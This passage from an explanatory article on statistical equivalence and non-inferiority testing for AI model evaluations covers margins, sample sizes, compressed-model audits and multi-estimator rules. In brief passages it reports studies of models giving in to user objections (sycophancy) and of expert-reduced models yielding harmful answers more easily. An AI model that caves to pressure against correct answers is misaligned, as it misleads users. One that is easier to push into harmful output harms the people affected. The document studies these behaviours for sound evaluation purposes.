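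| 400 | 24 | 22 | 0.88 | −3.3 to +2.3 | Inconclusive |
| 20,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 0.04 | −0.9 to −0.1 | A real difference, but a negligible one |
| 2,000 | 135 | 95 | 0.01 | −3.2 to −0.8 | A real difference, perhaps large enough to matter |

The 20,000-question evaluation has the same observed difference as the two above it. It has enough data to show that the new version is slightly worse and that the loss is well under 2 points. An evaluator who only tested for a difference would report a significant drop in accuracy, which is true but could easily alarm people needlessly.

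In the last row the evaluator can't tell whether the loss exceeds the margin. The evaluator could claim that it does only if the whole interval were below −2. Lakens's textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, calls a test of that claim a minimum effect test.

Published AI evaluations can also find differences that are real but negligible. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles in English and Korean, and set a margin of 10 points in advance. On the directly translated puzzles, the gaps for the 12 models that scored above a minimum ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, all within the margin. The largest gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, its 90% interval runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero but still lies inside the margin. A 10-point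 margin is generous, though. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 by only 7.6 points on the English versions of the translated puzzles, and few people would call those two models interchangeable on that evidence.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) includes a listening test that compared a small language model trained by the team with GPT-4o mini. Eleven people made requests, such as changing the sound of a clip, and rated how well each model adjusted the audio. The small model scored 0.115 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from +0.002 to +0.229. The interval lies within the equivalence margin of 0.25 points but excludes zero, which suggests a real difference too small to matter.

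However, the difference is not significant under the usual two-sided test (p = 0.095), and the 95% interval runs from −0.020 to 0.250. It is significant only under a one-sided test at 5%, which is the same as checking whether a 90% interval excludes zero. Stylianou and colleagues also ran the equivalence test after the ordinary test was non-significant. They defend their margin of 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of thumb, which would have allowed 0.44, but a margin of 0.2 would have reversed the conclusion. Without a record that they chose the margin before seeing the ratings, a reader can't give the result full weight.

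### Non-inferiority: when only harm matters

An equivalence test guards against changes in both directions, but many safety claims only require ruling out a change for the worse. Suppose the company with the medicines assistant finds that on 42 of its 600 questions only the old version's answer is dangerous, and on 18 only the new version's is. The rate of dangerous answers has fallen by 4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −6.1 to −1.9. With a margin of 2 points, the new version fails an equivalence test because it may be safer by more than the margin.

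The company needs a non-inferiority test, which is the half of TOST that checks for harm. For a rate of dangerous answers, harm means an increase, so the upper end of the interval has to be below +2. The upper end is −1.9, so the new version passes easily. For accuracy, harm means a decrease, so the lower end has to be above −m. Because only one end matters, the 90% interval still gives an error rate of 5%.

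*SafeStart* (2026) uses this kind of test on language models that activate only some of their internal components, called experts, for each token. Activating fewer experts saves computation but can make it easier to get harmful answers from a model. The proposed remedy passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in harmful answers, compared with the original model, is below +3 points. The researchers disclose that they set this margin after running two of their models, and they separately report which changes were significant in the five models they ran later.

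A natural alternative for many developers would be to release an update unless a test detects harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) uses a simulation to compare this rule with one that releases an update only if it passes a non-inferiority test in every group of cases. The candidate model is better than the current one in 31 groups but 0.022 worse in the other, which exceeds the margin of 0.02. With 512 cases per group, the first rule released the candidate 99.7% of the time and the second released it 2.6% of the time.

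The contrast is this large partly because the loss is barely over the margin, where no test on 512 cases could be expected to detect it. The strict rule can also block good updates. One safe candidate in the simulation is better by 0.01 in every group, but if the 32 groups are independent, it would pass all 32 tests only about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants the protection of the strict rule without blocking most good updates has to collect more data.

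The evaluator should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided claim before seeing the results. Otherwise, if the model fails the upper test, the evaluator can claim afterwards that only the lower one mattered.

### How many questions the test needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how large an evaluation has to be. The usual starting assumption is that the true difference is zero. The observed difference D then varies around zero with a standard error of √(d / n), where d is the discordance rate and n the number of questions. The two versions pass when D is more than 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the margin, and the probability of that is

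power = 2 × Φ(m / SE − z₁₋α) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, z₁₋α is the value that such a variable stays below with probability 1 − α, and α is 0.05. Setting the power to 1 − β and solving for n gives

n = d × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / m².

The β/2 is there because the test can fail on either side. An evaluator who wants 80% power accepts a 20% chance of failure, and when the true difference is zero that chance splits evenly. In 10% of evaluations D falls too low, and in 10% it comes out too high. The relevant z-value is therefore the one for 90%, which is 1.282. For a discordance rate of 0.12 and a margin of 2 points,

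n = 0.12 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,570.

Singh's paper on compressed language models has tables of such sample sizes and gives 1,855 for the same case. Its formula uses the z-value for 1 − β, 0.842, but should use the one for 1 − β/2. This allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so an evaluation with 1,855 questions has a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%. An appendix explains why the z-value for α is one-sided but doesn't discuss the one for β.

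Lakens's formula uses β/2. His table lists 1,713 people per group for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, and he notes that a paired design needs half that number of pairs, or about 857. The formula above also gives 857, but Singh's gives 619.

All of Singh's sample sizes therefore need to rise by about 39%. For a typical compressed model and a 2-point margin, MMLU needs about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, needs about 1,040 instead of 749. Singh calls the figures lower bounds because a true difference other than zero would require more questions, but they are too low even when the true difference is zero.

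The correction also reverses Singh's claim that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than establishing equivalence within it. With 80% power, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,350 questions, fewer than the 2,570 needed to establish equivalence. Lakens likewise says that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary tests.

Singh's formula is right for a non-inferiority test, which checks only one bound. If the true difference is zero, 1,855 questions give 80% power to show that a compressed model is not worse by 2 points or more. In a similar comparison in Lakens's chapter, with two separate groups of people, a two-sided equivalence test needs 88 people per group for 90% power, and a one-sided test needs 70.

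Updates and compression usually change something, so the true difference is unlikely to be exactly zero. The equivalence test needs about 3,350 questions for 80% power if the new version is truly 0.5 points worse, and about 7,400 if it is 1 point worse. If the true difference equals the margin, the chance of passing stays at about 5%, the test's intended error rate, however many questions the evaluator adds. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

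The evaluator also has to estimate the discordance rate before running both versions. The estimate can come from a pilot on other questions or from similar pairs of models, and it is safer to guess high. The 2,000-question evaluation in the worked example succeeded, but even if the true difference was zero, it had about a 32% chance of failing to show equivalence (a power of about 68%).

### Bayesian alternatives

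Bayesian methods express uncertainty about the true difference as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which represents their beliefs before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior. With a nearly flat prior, which favours no particular value, the probability that the true difference lies within 2 points of zero is 98% in the worked example and 74% in the 400-question evaluation. Many people want this kind of probability from a p-value, but a p-value can't provide it.

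To turn the posterior into a decision, the analyst can set a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which serves as the margin. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) describes a rule based on the 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the interval lies wholly inside the region, the analyst treats the difference as practically zero, and if wholly outside, the analyst rejects zero. In the worked example, the interval runs from −1.99 to +0.99 and only just fits inside the region, because a 95% interval is wider than the 90% interval that TOST uses. Lakens objects in his chapter that the choice of 95% doesn't follow from any desired error rate.

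Another option is a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses. For equivalence, it is the odds after seeing the data that the difference lies inside the margin, divided by the odds before seeing the data. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links the two methods and shows how to compute the Bayes factor from posterior samples.

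The Bayes factor depends much more heavily on the prior than the posterior probability of equivalence does. In the 2,000-question example, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points gives a Bayes factor of about 33 in favour of equivalence. Widening the standard deviation to 20 points raises the Bayes factor to about 460, because the wider prior assigns a lower probability to a small difference to begin with. The posterior probability only falls from 99% to 98%.

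In 2021, Linde and colleagues used simulations to compare the Bayes factor with TOST and the ROPE procedure, and recommended the Bayes factor. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after adjusting all three methods to have the same maximum rate of falsely finding equivalence. The methods then missed true equivalence almost equally often. The Bayes factor's apparent advantage had come from how strictly each method was set, so the choice between them depends mostly on which statistical philosophy the analyst accepts.

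Prior information can help when data are scarce, but it can also decide the result. Suppose a developer believes that updates rarely matter and uses a prior with a standard deviation of 1 point. With the 400-question evaluation, the 95% interval now runs from about −1.8 to +1.6, and the update passes. It would have passed even without any questions, because 95% of that prior already lies within 2 points of zero. A Bayesian equivalence claim therefore needs a registered prior as well as a registered margin.

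## Choosing the margin, and what claims of "no difference" have shown

A wider margin makes an equivalence test easier to pass. The 400-question evaluation in the previous section had a 90% interval from −3.3 to +2.3 points, so it fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 3.5. Any evaluation, however small its sample, passes if the margin extends past the end of the interval farther from zero. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the interval therefore has as much freedom as one who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the scores.

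Suppose an update makes a model 3 points worse, and an evaluation with 1,200 questions and a discordance rate of 12% measures the change with a standard error of about 1 point. The update passes about 0.4% of the time with a margin of 2 points, and about 64% of the time with a margin of 5 points. If the developer settles on 5 points because the update failed at 2, it would be correct to report that the loss is within 5 points. But the developer will probably write "no meaningful loss" in the release note, and readers can't tell from that how the margin was chosen.

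### Four ways to justify a margin

The most direct way to justify a margin is by the harm a difference of that size would do. If the assistant that answers questions about medicines handles a million questions a month, a margin of 2 percentage points tolerates up to 20,000 more dangerous answers each month. People who know no statistics can debate whether that is acceptable. The weakness of this method is that a company knows exactly what a delayed release costs and can leave the harm to patients vague. It can also reuse a margin that made sense for a different measure. Two points is a small change in an accuracy of 79%, but if 1% of answers are dangerous, a 2-point margin lets that rate triple.

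Another way to justify a margin is to use the variation that people already tolerate, such as the disagreement between two pharmacists grading the same answers, or between two runs of the same model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this kind of variation when studying what happens when a research pipeline replaces the language model that scores its proposals with a newer version. To decide whether the new judge had reordered the proposals, they also had each judge score the same proposals twice. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between a judge's two sets of scores was mostly between 0.68 and 0.82, but it was only 0.34 for the older Mistral judge.

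All three replacements changed the order by more than this noise. But a replacement whose agreement with the old Mistral judge was just 0.35 would have counted as within the old judge's noise, so a noisier instrument is easier to replace. Random disagreement between graders also averages out over many answers, but a real 3-point difference between models does not.

Researchers often set the margin at the smallest effect they would find worth reporting. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the design of language models limits how many steps of a puzzle the models can track exactly. They reasoned that, if so, training a model on solutions of the best length should add less than 3 points of accuracy, whereas a rival explanation implies at least 5. The training added 0.9 points.

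Guo and colleagues say that they set both thresholds themselves. They based the threshold of 5 on the average gain in another condition of their study, because the rival account gives no figure. A gain of 0.9 is small by almost any standard, but the estimate also has to be precise. If it came from three training runs, the 90% interval would stay below 3 points only if the runs had a standard deviation under about 1.25 points. The larger problem with this justification is that an effect too small to interest a journal may still matter to the people it harms.

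The easiest way to justify a margin is to cite a convention. Margins of 2 or 5 points are common, and a convention at least predates the study. But there are several conventions, so an evaluator can pick one wide enough for the result to pass. Conventions expressed in standard deviations have another problem, because a noisier measure has a larger standard deviation and therefore a wider margin in points.

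Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, show one way to limit this. They had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers. Eight models had similar ratings, and all 28 pairs of those eight were equivalent at a margin of 5 percentage points, which the researchers describe as pre-specified. At a margin of 3 points, 24 pairs were equivalent. Five percentage points on their scale is only a fifth of a point on the five-point rating form, so the margin is smaller than it sounds. Reporting both margins lets readers see that four of the 28 conclusions depend on the choice of margin.

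### The audit of compressed models

Compression lets a language model run with less computing power or memory, usually by storing its weights at lower precision. Developers often describe a compressed model as having "negligible degradation", which is a claim of equivalence. Singh registered an audit of such claims before calculating any verdicts. The audit covered official model cards, papers that introduce compression methods, and documentation from companies whose software runs the models.

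The search produced 17 claims. Singh excluded one because its recorded quotation had been pieced together from a table cell. None of the other 16 had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten were stated only in words, and six included a numerical result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None of the 16 came with question-by-question outputs for the tasks the claim was about, though three had outputs for other tasks. Without those outputs, nobody outside the organisation can run a paired test, whatever margin they prefer.

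Singh calls none of the claims false, and 16 claims are too few to describe the whole field. The coding also depends on one person, who used two separate language-model sessions to extract the details and then resolved the differences between the results.

By Singh's formula, ten of the 16 sources had enough questions for a 2-point margin and one had too few. The other five reported too little to judge. The one with too few was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, which had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010. But the formula underestimates the number of questions needed, as the previous section explained. The corrected requirement for the GPTQ paper is about 2,780, and any of the ten that exceeded its requirement by less than 39% would also fall short. The requirements also rest on borrowed discordance rates, since no source reported its own.

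Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records to find out how much compression changes a model's answers. Each compares a compressed model with its original on one task. Most involve compressed versions that members of the public made of models from around 2023, and the rest come from one vendor's releases of Llama 3.1.

| | Community versions | One vendor's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
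| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different.)

The vendor's releases changed the models far less, yet a larger share of them fell in the last row. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and the tests were still too small to show that the changes were negligible.

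The small size of some tasks explains much of that last row. Some are single MMLU subjects with perhaps 200 questions. At that size, even when the models' scores tie, the 90% interval fits inside a 2-point margin only if the models disagree on fewer than 3% of the questions. Combining subjects would settle many of these cases. The last row therefore shows more about the limits of a single small task than about whether compression does harm.

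### Changes that cancel out

Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median discordance rate was 12.0% and the median net change was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The net change was small because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

In the most extreme case, a compressed model and its original had identical scores on an MMLU subject with 198 questions. Compression had made 34 right answers wrong and corrected 34 others. McNemar's test gives p = 1.0, and a model card could truthfully report no change in accuracy, even though these changes affected about a third of the answers. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −6.9 to +6.9 points, so the tie also doesn't show that accuracy would be unchanged on similar questions. Scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, and in 128 of those some answers had changed.

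The ratio of about five depends on the number of questions. Suppose compression leaves a model's true accuracy unchanged but changes 12% of its answers. The median net change would then be about a seventh of the discordance rate on 200 questions and about a twenty-third on 2,000, because random gains and losses cancel more completely in a larger test. A large ratio can therefore accompany a sound claim that accuracy hasn't changed, but it undermines the stronger claim that the model behaves the same. An evaluator who wants to claim that must also set a separate limit on the discordance rate in advance.

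Differences cancelled out even more completely when Singh compared two compressed models with each other. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B compressed with GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, scored 74.28% and 73.70% on GSM8K, averaged over five runs, but differed on 17.7% of the questions. Both methods use a sample of text to calibrate the compression. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method scored higher, so someone who wanted either method to win could often have got that result by choosing the sample.

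Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate beside the net change.
4. State the number of questions used and the number required.
5. Release the question-by-question outputs.

The fifth item takes a few megabytes of storage and is the most useful to a sceptical reader, who can use the outputs to repeat the test at another margin. The second item is easy to skip. Singh's own illustration of the standard, the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, gives a 2-point margin and a 95% interval from −2.24 to +1.34 but no equivalence test result.

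### A margin taken from the results

Singh's registered plan was to judge each claim at a margin of 2 points, and also "at the claim's own margin when it states one". Singh first applied the 2-point margin and flagged one of the 12 claims as resting on too few questions. Singh then reread the plan and treated the largest change each source had reported as that source's own margin, which raised the number of flagged claims to five. Singh then set aside a claim about image captions, which the test could not score as right or wrong, and this reduced the number to four, the published figure for ten days.

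Singh withdrew it on 31 July 2026. No source had stated a margin, so the clause in the plan never applied. With the margin back at 2 points, one of the 11 claims fell short, the same one the first pass had flagged.

It was a mistake to use the measured change as the margin, because a developer who measures a change of 0.15 points hasn't said that a change of 0.2 would matter. A margin of 0.15 points would also require an impractically large test, with about 457,000 questions at a discordance rate of 12%. If margins were set this way, the closer a compressed model came to its original, the more questions its developer would need.

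Setting a margin from the results is usually a concern because it favors developers. In this case it made developers look worse and gave the auditor a better headline. Singh left the whole sequence of counts on record, so readers can see how much the margin contributed to the count of four.

### Reporting the tightest margin

An evaluator can also decline to choose a margin and report the smallest one at which the data would pass. For an observed difference D with standard error SE, this is

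tightest margin = |D| + 1.645 × SE,

the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In the 2,000-question example of the previous section, it is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.76, or about 1.75 points. A reader who cares about differences of 2 points can accept that the versions are equivalent, and a reader who cares about 1 point can't. Although the figure comes from the data, it is an honest bound, because it falls below the true size of the difference in at most 5% of evaluations.

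*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to test whether language models can detect changes to their internal computation. Ferrara altered activations inside eight open models and then asked each model whether anything had changed. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model reports a change more strongly after a real alteration than after a sham one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 11,216 paired trials, the score was about 0.5007, and the tightest margin was below 0.15 percentage points.

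Hardly anyone would call an effect that small an ability to introspect, so the missing margin doesn't matter here. Ferrara also showed that the procedure could have detected the ability, since a model trained to report such alterations scored about 1.0.

The bound is tight partly because the models' answers varied little. If they had said yes and no about equally often, 11,216 pairs could not have given a bound much below half a point. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, so it scored exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration, and it scored 0.647 when judged on confidence. The bound of 0.15 points applies to what the models said had happened and doesn't rule out other traces of the alteration in their output.

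Zhang and Yang took their margins from the data, so they call them "exclusion bounds". They warn that such a bound rules out effects at least that large but doesn't show that smaller effects are too small to matter. The bounds below come from their attempts to explain why old and new judges score differently, and from a related test of whether authors can tailor proposals to one judge. All figures are in standard deviations of the scores.

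| Question | Proposals | Estimate | Tightest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving both judges the same facts narrow the gap between them? | 128 | +0.060 | ±0.143 |
| Do relevant facts narrow it more than irrelevant ones? | 128 | −0.088 | ±0.174 |
| Does revising for one judge please another judge more than generic revision does? | 20 | +0.062 | ±0.262 |
| Does describing a proposal's real flaw narrow the gap more than describing a flaw from another proposal? | 33 | −0.082 | ±0.427 |

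All four estimates are close to zero, and none is significant. The margins still differ threefold, because they depend mostly on the amount and quality of the data.

The last row was a replication of an exploratory analysis, which had found an effect of 0.214 in two other pairs of judges. The replication's 95% interval runs from −0.493 to +0.329, which includes 0.214, so it couldn't rule out the earlier effect. Zhang and Yang call the replication "null" in their main text, but they say in an appendix that a bound this wide makes a result inconclusive rather than null, which is the better description.

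### Confirmed nulls, unresolved results and small effects

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, separate these verdicts more consistently. They examined SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in to objections to its answer. The objections end with an instruction to reply concisely, which the researchers moved, word for word, into the original question. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in 5.1 points less often. Qwen3-4B gave in 0.7 points more often, which over 196 questions was equivalent to no change within a pre-specified margin of 4.5 points (p = 0.0415).

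They call this their one confirmed null. They ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions, with only 36 items for Qwen3-4B, and found a change of −7.8 points. They call that result unresolved because the data could not support a margin tighter than about 15.2 points. A repeat of the test with an uncompressed copy of the model justified their caution, as the change was −11.1 points and significant (p = 0.0455). It is unclear whether the first multiple-choice result was non-significant, because the paper gives its p-value as 0.10 in one place and 0.017 in another.

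The p-value of the confirmed null implies that it holds only for margins of about 4.3 points or wider, so a margin of 4 would have left it unresolved too. It also applies to only one wording of the objection. When the objection named a rival answer, moving the instruction changed the rate by −4.6 points for Llama and −4.8 for Qwen. Only Llama's change was significant, but the two changes are so similar that they give no reason to think the instruction's position affects one model and not the other.

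A declared minimum is just as useful when results are significant. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) studied biases known from human psychology and tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces them. The plan, published before the main data collection, named the smallest effect of interest for each test, such as 5 percentage points for a probability. Of 45 registered tests, 11 stayed significant after allowing for missing answers. Only one of the 11 showed an effect clearly larger than the declared minimum, and in that test asking for five estimates raised one model's error by about 10 points instead of reducing it.

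The other ten estimates were below the minimum. Without the minimum, a summary could have listed 11 significant findings and let readers assume that they all mattered. But an estimate below the minimum doesn't prove that the true effect is below it. One of the ten, for a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 4.5 points with an interval from 2.8 to 6.5, which extends past the 5-point minimum.

In Jhang's follow-up experiments, asking for the five estimates in ascending order reduced a Gemma model's error by 0.76 points (interval −1.64 to −0.13), with a declared minimum of 1.5. For a Nemotron model, it reduced the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded questions by 0.21 points (interval −0.45 to −0.03), with a declared minimum of 2. Both effects are significant and both estimates are smaller than the minimum, but only the Nemotron effect is shown to be negligible, because the Gemma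 interval extends past its minimum.

### Who should set the margin

In all these studies the researchers set their own margins or reported the ones their data gave. That is tolerable when little depends on the answer, but harder to defend when a developer wants to report that an update did no harm, because a wider margin makes that finding more likely and reduces the data needed to reach it. Registration proves that the developer chose the margin before a certain date, but it doesn't show that a margin of, say, 10 points is justified.

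In generic drug testing, the regulator sets the margin and the manufacturer has to meet it. The medicines company could similarly ask a hospital or a patient-safety body to set the limit, stated as extra dangerous answers per million questions. The company would then decide how many questions to run. If it thought the limit was too expensive to test, it would have to say so openly, and the hospital or safety body could weigh that cost against the harm.

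An outside body can also set a bad margin. Rivals and critics gain from a narrow one, as the withdrawn count in the compression audit shows, and a narrow margin can keep a useful update from patients because the test has too few questions to show that the update meets it. Whoever sets the margin should publish the reasoning, including what a difference of that size would mean for users and how many questions it would take to rule out such a difference. If no outside body is willing to set a margin, the company can report the narrowest one its data support and release the outputs so that a hospital can apply a stricter limit of its own.

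Even a well-chosen margin limits only the harm from a single update. Suppose each of five updates raises the assistant's rate of dangerous answers by 1 percentage point. With enough questions, each update will pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin against the version before it, and the rate will have risen by 5 points. Zhang and Yang note that their own bounds don't limit the build-up of small effects over repeated rounds either. The company can guard against this by testing each new build against both the latest version and a fixed reference version, using the same margin.

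## Requiring several estimators to agree before accepting a null result

A well-chosen equivalence margin does not protect against a bad estimator. For example, the strict answer rule for GSM8K rejected hundreds of correct answers from one small model. If an update made that model worse at arithmetic, many of the newly wrong answers would be ones the rule had already rejected, so the measured loss would be smaller than the real one. With enough questions, an equivalence test could pass with a narrow interval around the wrong value.

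Evaluators often have several reasonable estimators and don't know which of them has a fault like this. They can protect themselves by refusing to accept a null result unless all the estimators support it:

1. Before seeing any results, name the estimand, the margin and a short list of estimators.
2. Run an equivalence test with each estimator, at the 5% level and with the same margin.
3. Accept the null only if every test passes.

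Agreement usually means that every estimator's 90% interval lies inside the margin. The p-value of the whole procedure is the largest of the individual p-values.

### The weak version

In a common but weaker form of this argument, an evaluator runs three ordinary tests for a difference, finds nothing significant, and calls the null "robust across methods". But tests with little power will agree on a null result whether or not there is a real difference. The 300-question test in the first section missed a real 3-point gap 73% of the time. Three such tests all miss it 39% of the time if they are independent, and up to 73% of the time if they share most of their random error, as analyses of one dataset do. With 100 questions the range is 68% to 88%, so agreement on a null result is easier to get with a smaller evaluation.

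With 300 questions and a 2-point margin, the equivalence tests could not pass, because each 90% interval would extend about 3.7 points on either side of the estimate.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the weak version worse. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether "gates", automatic checks that run before an AI agent changes a customer database, improve the agent's behaviour. In one of eight comparisons, the gates turned 17 successes into failures and only 4 failures into successes (p = 0.030). After a correction for the eight tests, p was 0.24. The correction is right for someone who claims to have found an effect. But a developer who wanted to report that the gates did no harm would benefit from it, and could make it stronger by adding more comparisons. (Im reports only that no effect was significant.)

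### Why one valid test is enough

Call an equivalence test valid if it passes at most 5% of the time whenever the true difference is at least as large as the margin. Suppose an evaluator uses three tests, of which only the second is valid. The other two may be as bad as you like. The rule can't accept the null unless the second test passes, so when the true difference is at least as large as the margin,

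P(all three pass) ≤ P(second test passes) ≤ 0.05.

The same argument works if the valid test is the first or the third, so the evaluator doesn't have to know which one it is. The tests don't have to be independent either.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger and Hsu (1996) apply the idea to drug comparisons in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. TOST is itself an example, because both of its one-sided tests have to reject. Berger and Hsu also warn that equivalence tests at the 5% level don't always correspond to 90% confidence intervals, so an evaluator with an unusual estimator should check the test's error rate directly.

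No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because every test must succeed. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast this with the union–intersection method, in which one success among several tests is enough. Each test then needs a significance threshold below 5% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

Drug regulators already use the intersection–union rule for positive claims. In 2017 draft guidance on trials with several outcomes, the US Food and Drug Administration gives the example of Alzheimer's drugs, which generally have to improve both scores on a cognitive test and a measure of daily functioning. Each outcome is tested at the usual 5% level. These outcomes are different quantities, whereas the estimators in the agreement rule all estimate the same one, and the evaluator requires several because some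 may be wrong.

### The cost in power

Requiring agreement makes it harder to accept a null that is true. If three independent tests each have 80% power to accept a true null, all three accept it with probability 0.8^3, or 51%. If the true difference is zero and every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 57%, and at a correlation of 0.9 it is about 70%. It can never exceed 80%, because all three tests can't accept the null more often than any one of them does.

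Requiring three tests to agree reduces power, but more data can restore it. If each test has 93.3% power, each fails 6.7% of the time, so the chance that any of the three fails is at most 20%, however the tests are correlated. For a 2-point margin and a discordance rate of 12%, this takes about 3,630 questions, compared with 2,570 for a single test with 80% power.

This calculation assumes that the estimators are equally precise, but they seldom are. The least precise one limits how often the rule can accept a true null. If human graders can only check enough answers to give their test 30% power, that limit is 30%.

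The FDA draft generally rejects compensating by relaxing each test's error rate to, say, 7% in drug trials, because this weakens the assurance on each outcome. The objection is just as strong here. If only one of the three tests is valid, the evaluator's only protection is that test's error rate, which would be 7%.

### A registered rule for a positive claim

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, registered an intersection–union rule for a claim that an effect exists. Sion tested whether a language model, while choosing between two paths in a small symbolic maze, internally represents the path it doesn't take. A probe, a small model that reads another model's internal activations, was trained to identify a particular state on that path. It got credit only if it was right in both of two related mazes. With six candidate states in each maze, random guessing would succeed in 1 of 36 pairs, or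 2.8%.

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Sion required it to beat four baselines, each of which stood for one such reason. The lower end of the 95% interval for the probe's advantage had to be above zero in all four comparisons. On 293 pairs of mazes, the probe scored 2.0%:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Probe's lead, in points (95% interval) | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe that reads only averaged word representations from the prompt | 0.0% | +2.0 (+0.7 to +3.8) | Yes |
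| Probes trained on scrambled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 (−2.1 to +2.0) | No |
| Simple text features plus the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 (−22.0 to −12.9) | No |
| Elimination of the other states | about 2.0% | +0.1 (−1.6 to +2.0) | No |

If one success had been enough, Sion could have reported a significant result for a probe that scored slightly below the guessing rate.

Sion compared one probe with several baselines, using the same estimator, a difference in accuracy, for each comparison. The agreement rule would apply several estimators to one comparison. The error guarantee follows the same logic in both cases, but a failure means something different. Sion's failed test leaves the positive claim unsupported but, as Sion says, doesn't show that the representation is absent.

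None of the evaluations discussed so far reports registering the full agreement rule for a null result. The closest is the release rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades*, which requires an update to pass a non-inferiority test in every group of cases. But each group has a separate estimand, and the study tried the rule only in a simulation.

### How to read a disagreement

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives a good picture of how far reasonable estimators can differ. The study asks whether users of a chatbot are less likely to send another message after the model refuses a request. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would mislead, because risky requests attract more refusals and come from users who tend to leave sooner anyway. But language models respond partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used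 this variation in public chat logs, with four estimators:

- Score matching compares refused and answered requests that have similar scores for riskiness. It ignores what the requests are about.
- Content matching also requires the two requests to be nearly the same in content, which leaves fewer pairs.
- The doubly robust estimator uses every conversation. One statistical model predicts whether the user would continue and another predicts whether the chatbot would refuse. In large samples the estimate is right if either model is right. This is Kireyev's main estimator.
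- The trimmed version drops requests that the chatbot would almost certainly refuse or almost certainly answer, since they have few fair comparisons.

Kireyev analysed 19 combinations of a chatbot and a group of conversations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. Among those 13, the main estimator differed from its trimmed version by at most 3.0 percentage points, from content matching by at most 13.2, and from score matching by at most 21.0.

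The 13-point gap came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, for which the main estimator put the effect of a refusal at −17.4 points and content matching put it at −30.6. Kireyev attributes the gap to the different populations, because content matching used only 330 pairs of near-duplicate requests. Each estimate may be right for the users it covers, and both support the claim that refusals drive people away.

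The 21-point gap for Vicuna-33b has a more worrying explanation, which is that score matching ignores content and so can treat very different requests as comparable. In one pair from a related model, it matched a request for code "to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. Score matching also gave a more negative estimate than the main estimator in 11 of the 13 cases, which suggests a bias in one direction, although Kireyev calls the overall pattern of disagreement symmetric.

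These gaps matter most for the six of the 13 cases in which Kireyev found no distinguishable effect. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model and conversations | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Trimmed | Content matching | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.2 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama-13b, not safety-tuned | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +0.1 | +1.5 | −4.1 |
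| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | +0.3 | −1.5 | −13.1 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −3.5 | −10.6 | −16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −4.8 | −6.2 | −14.1 |
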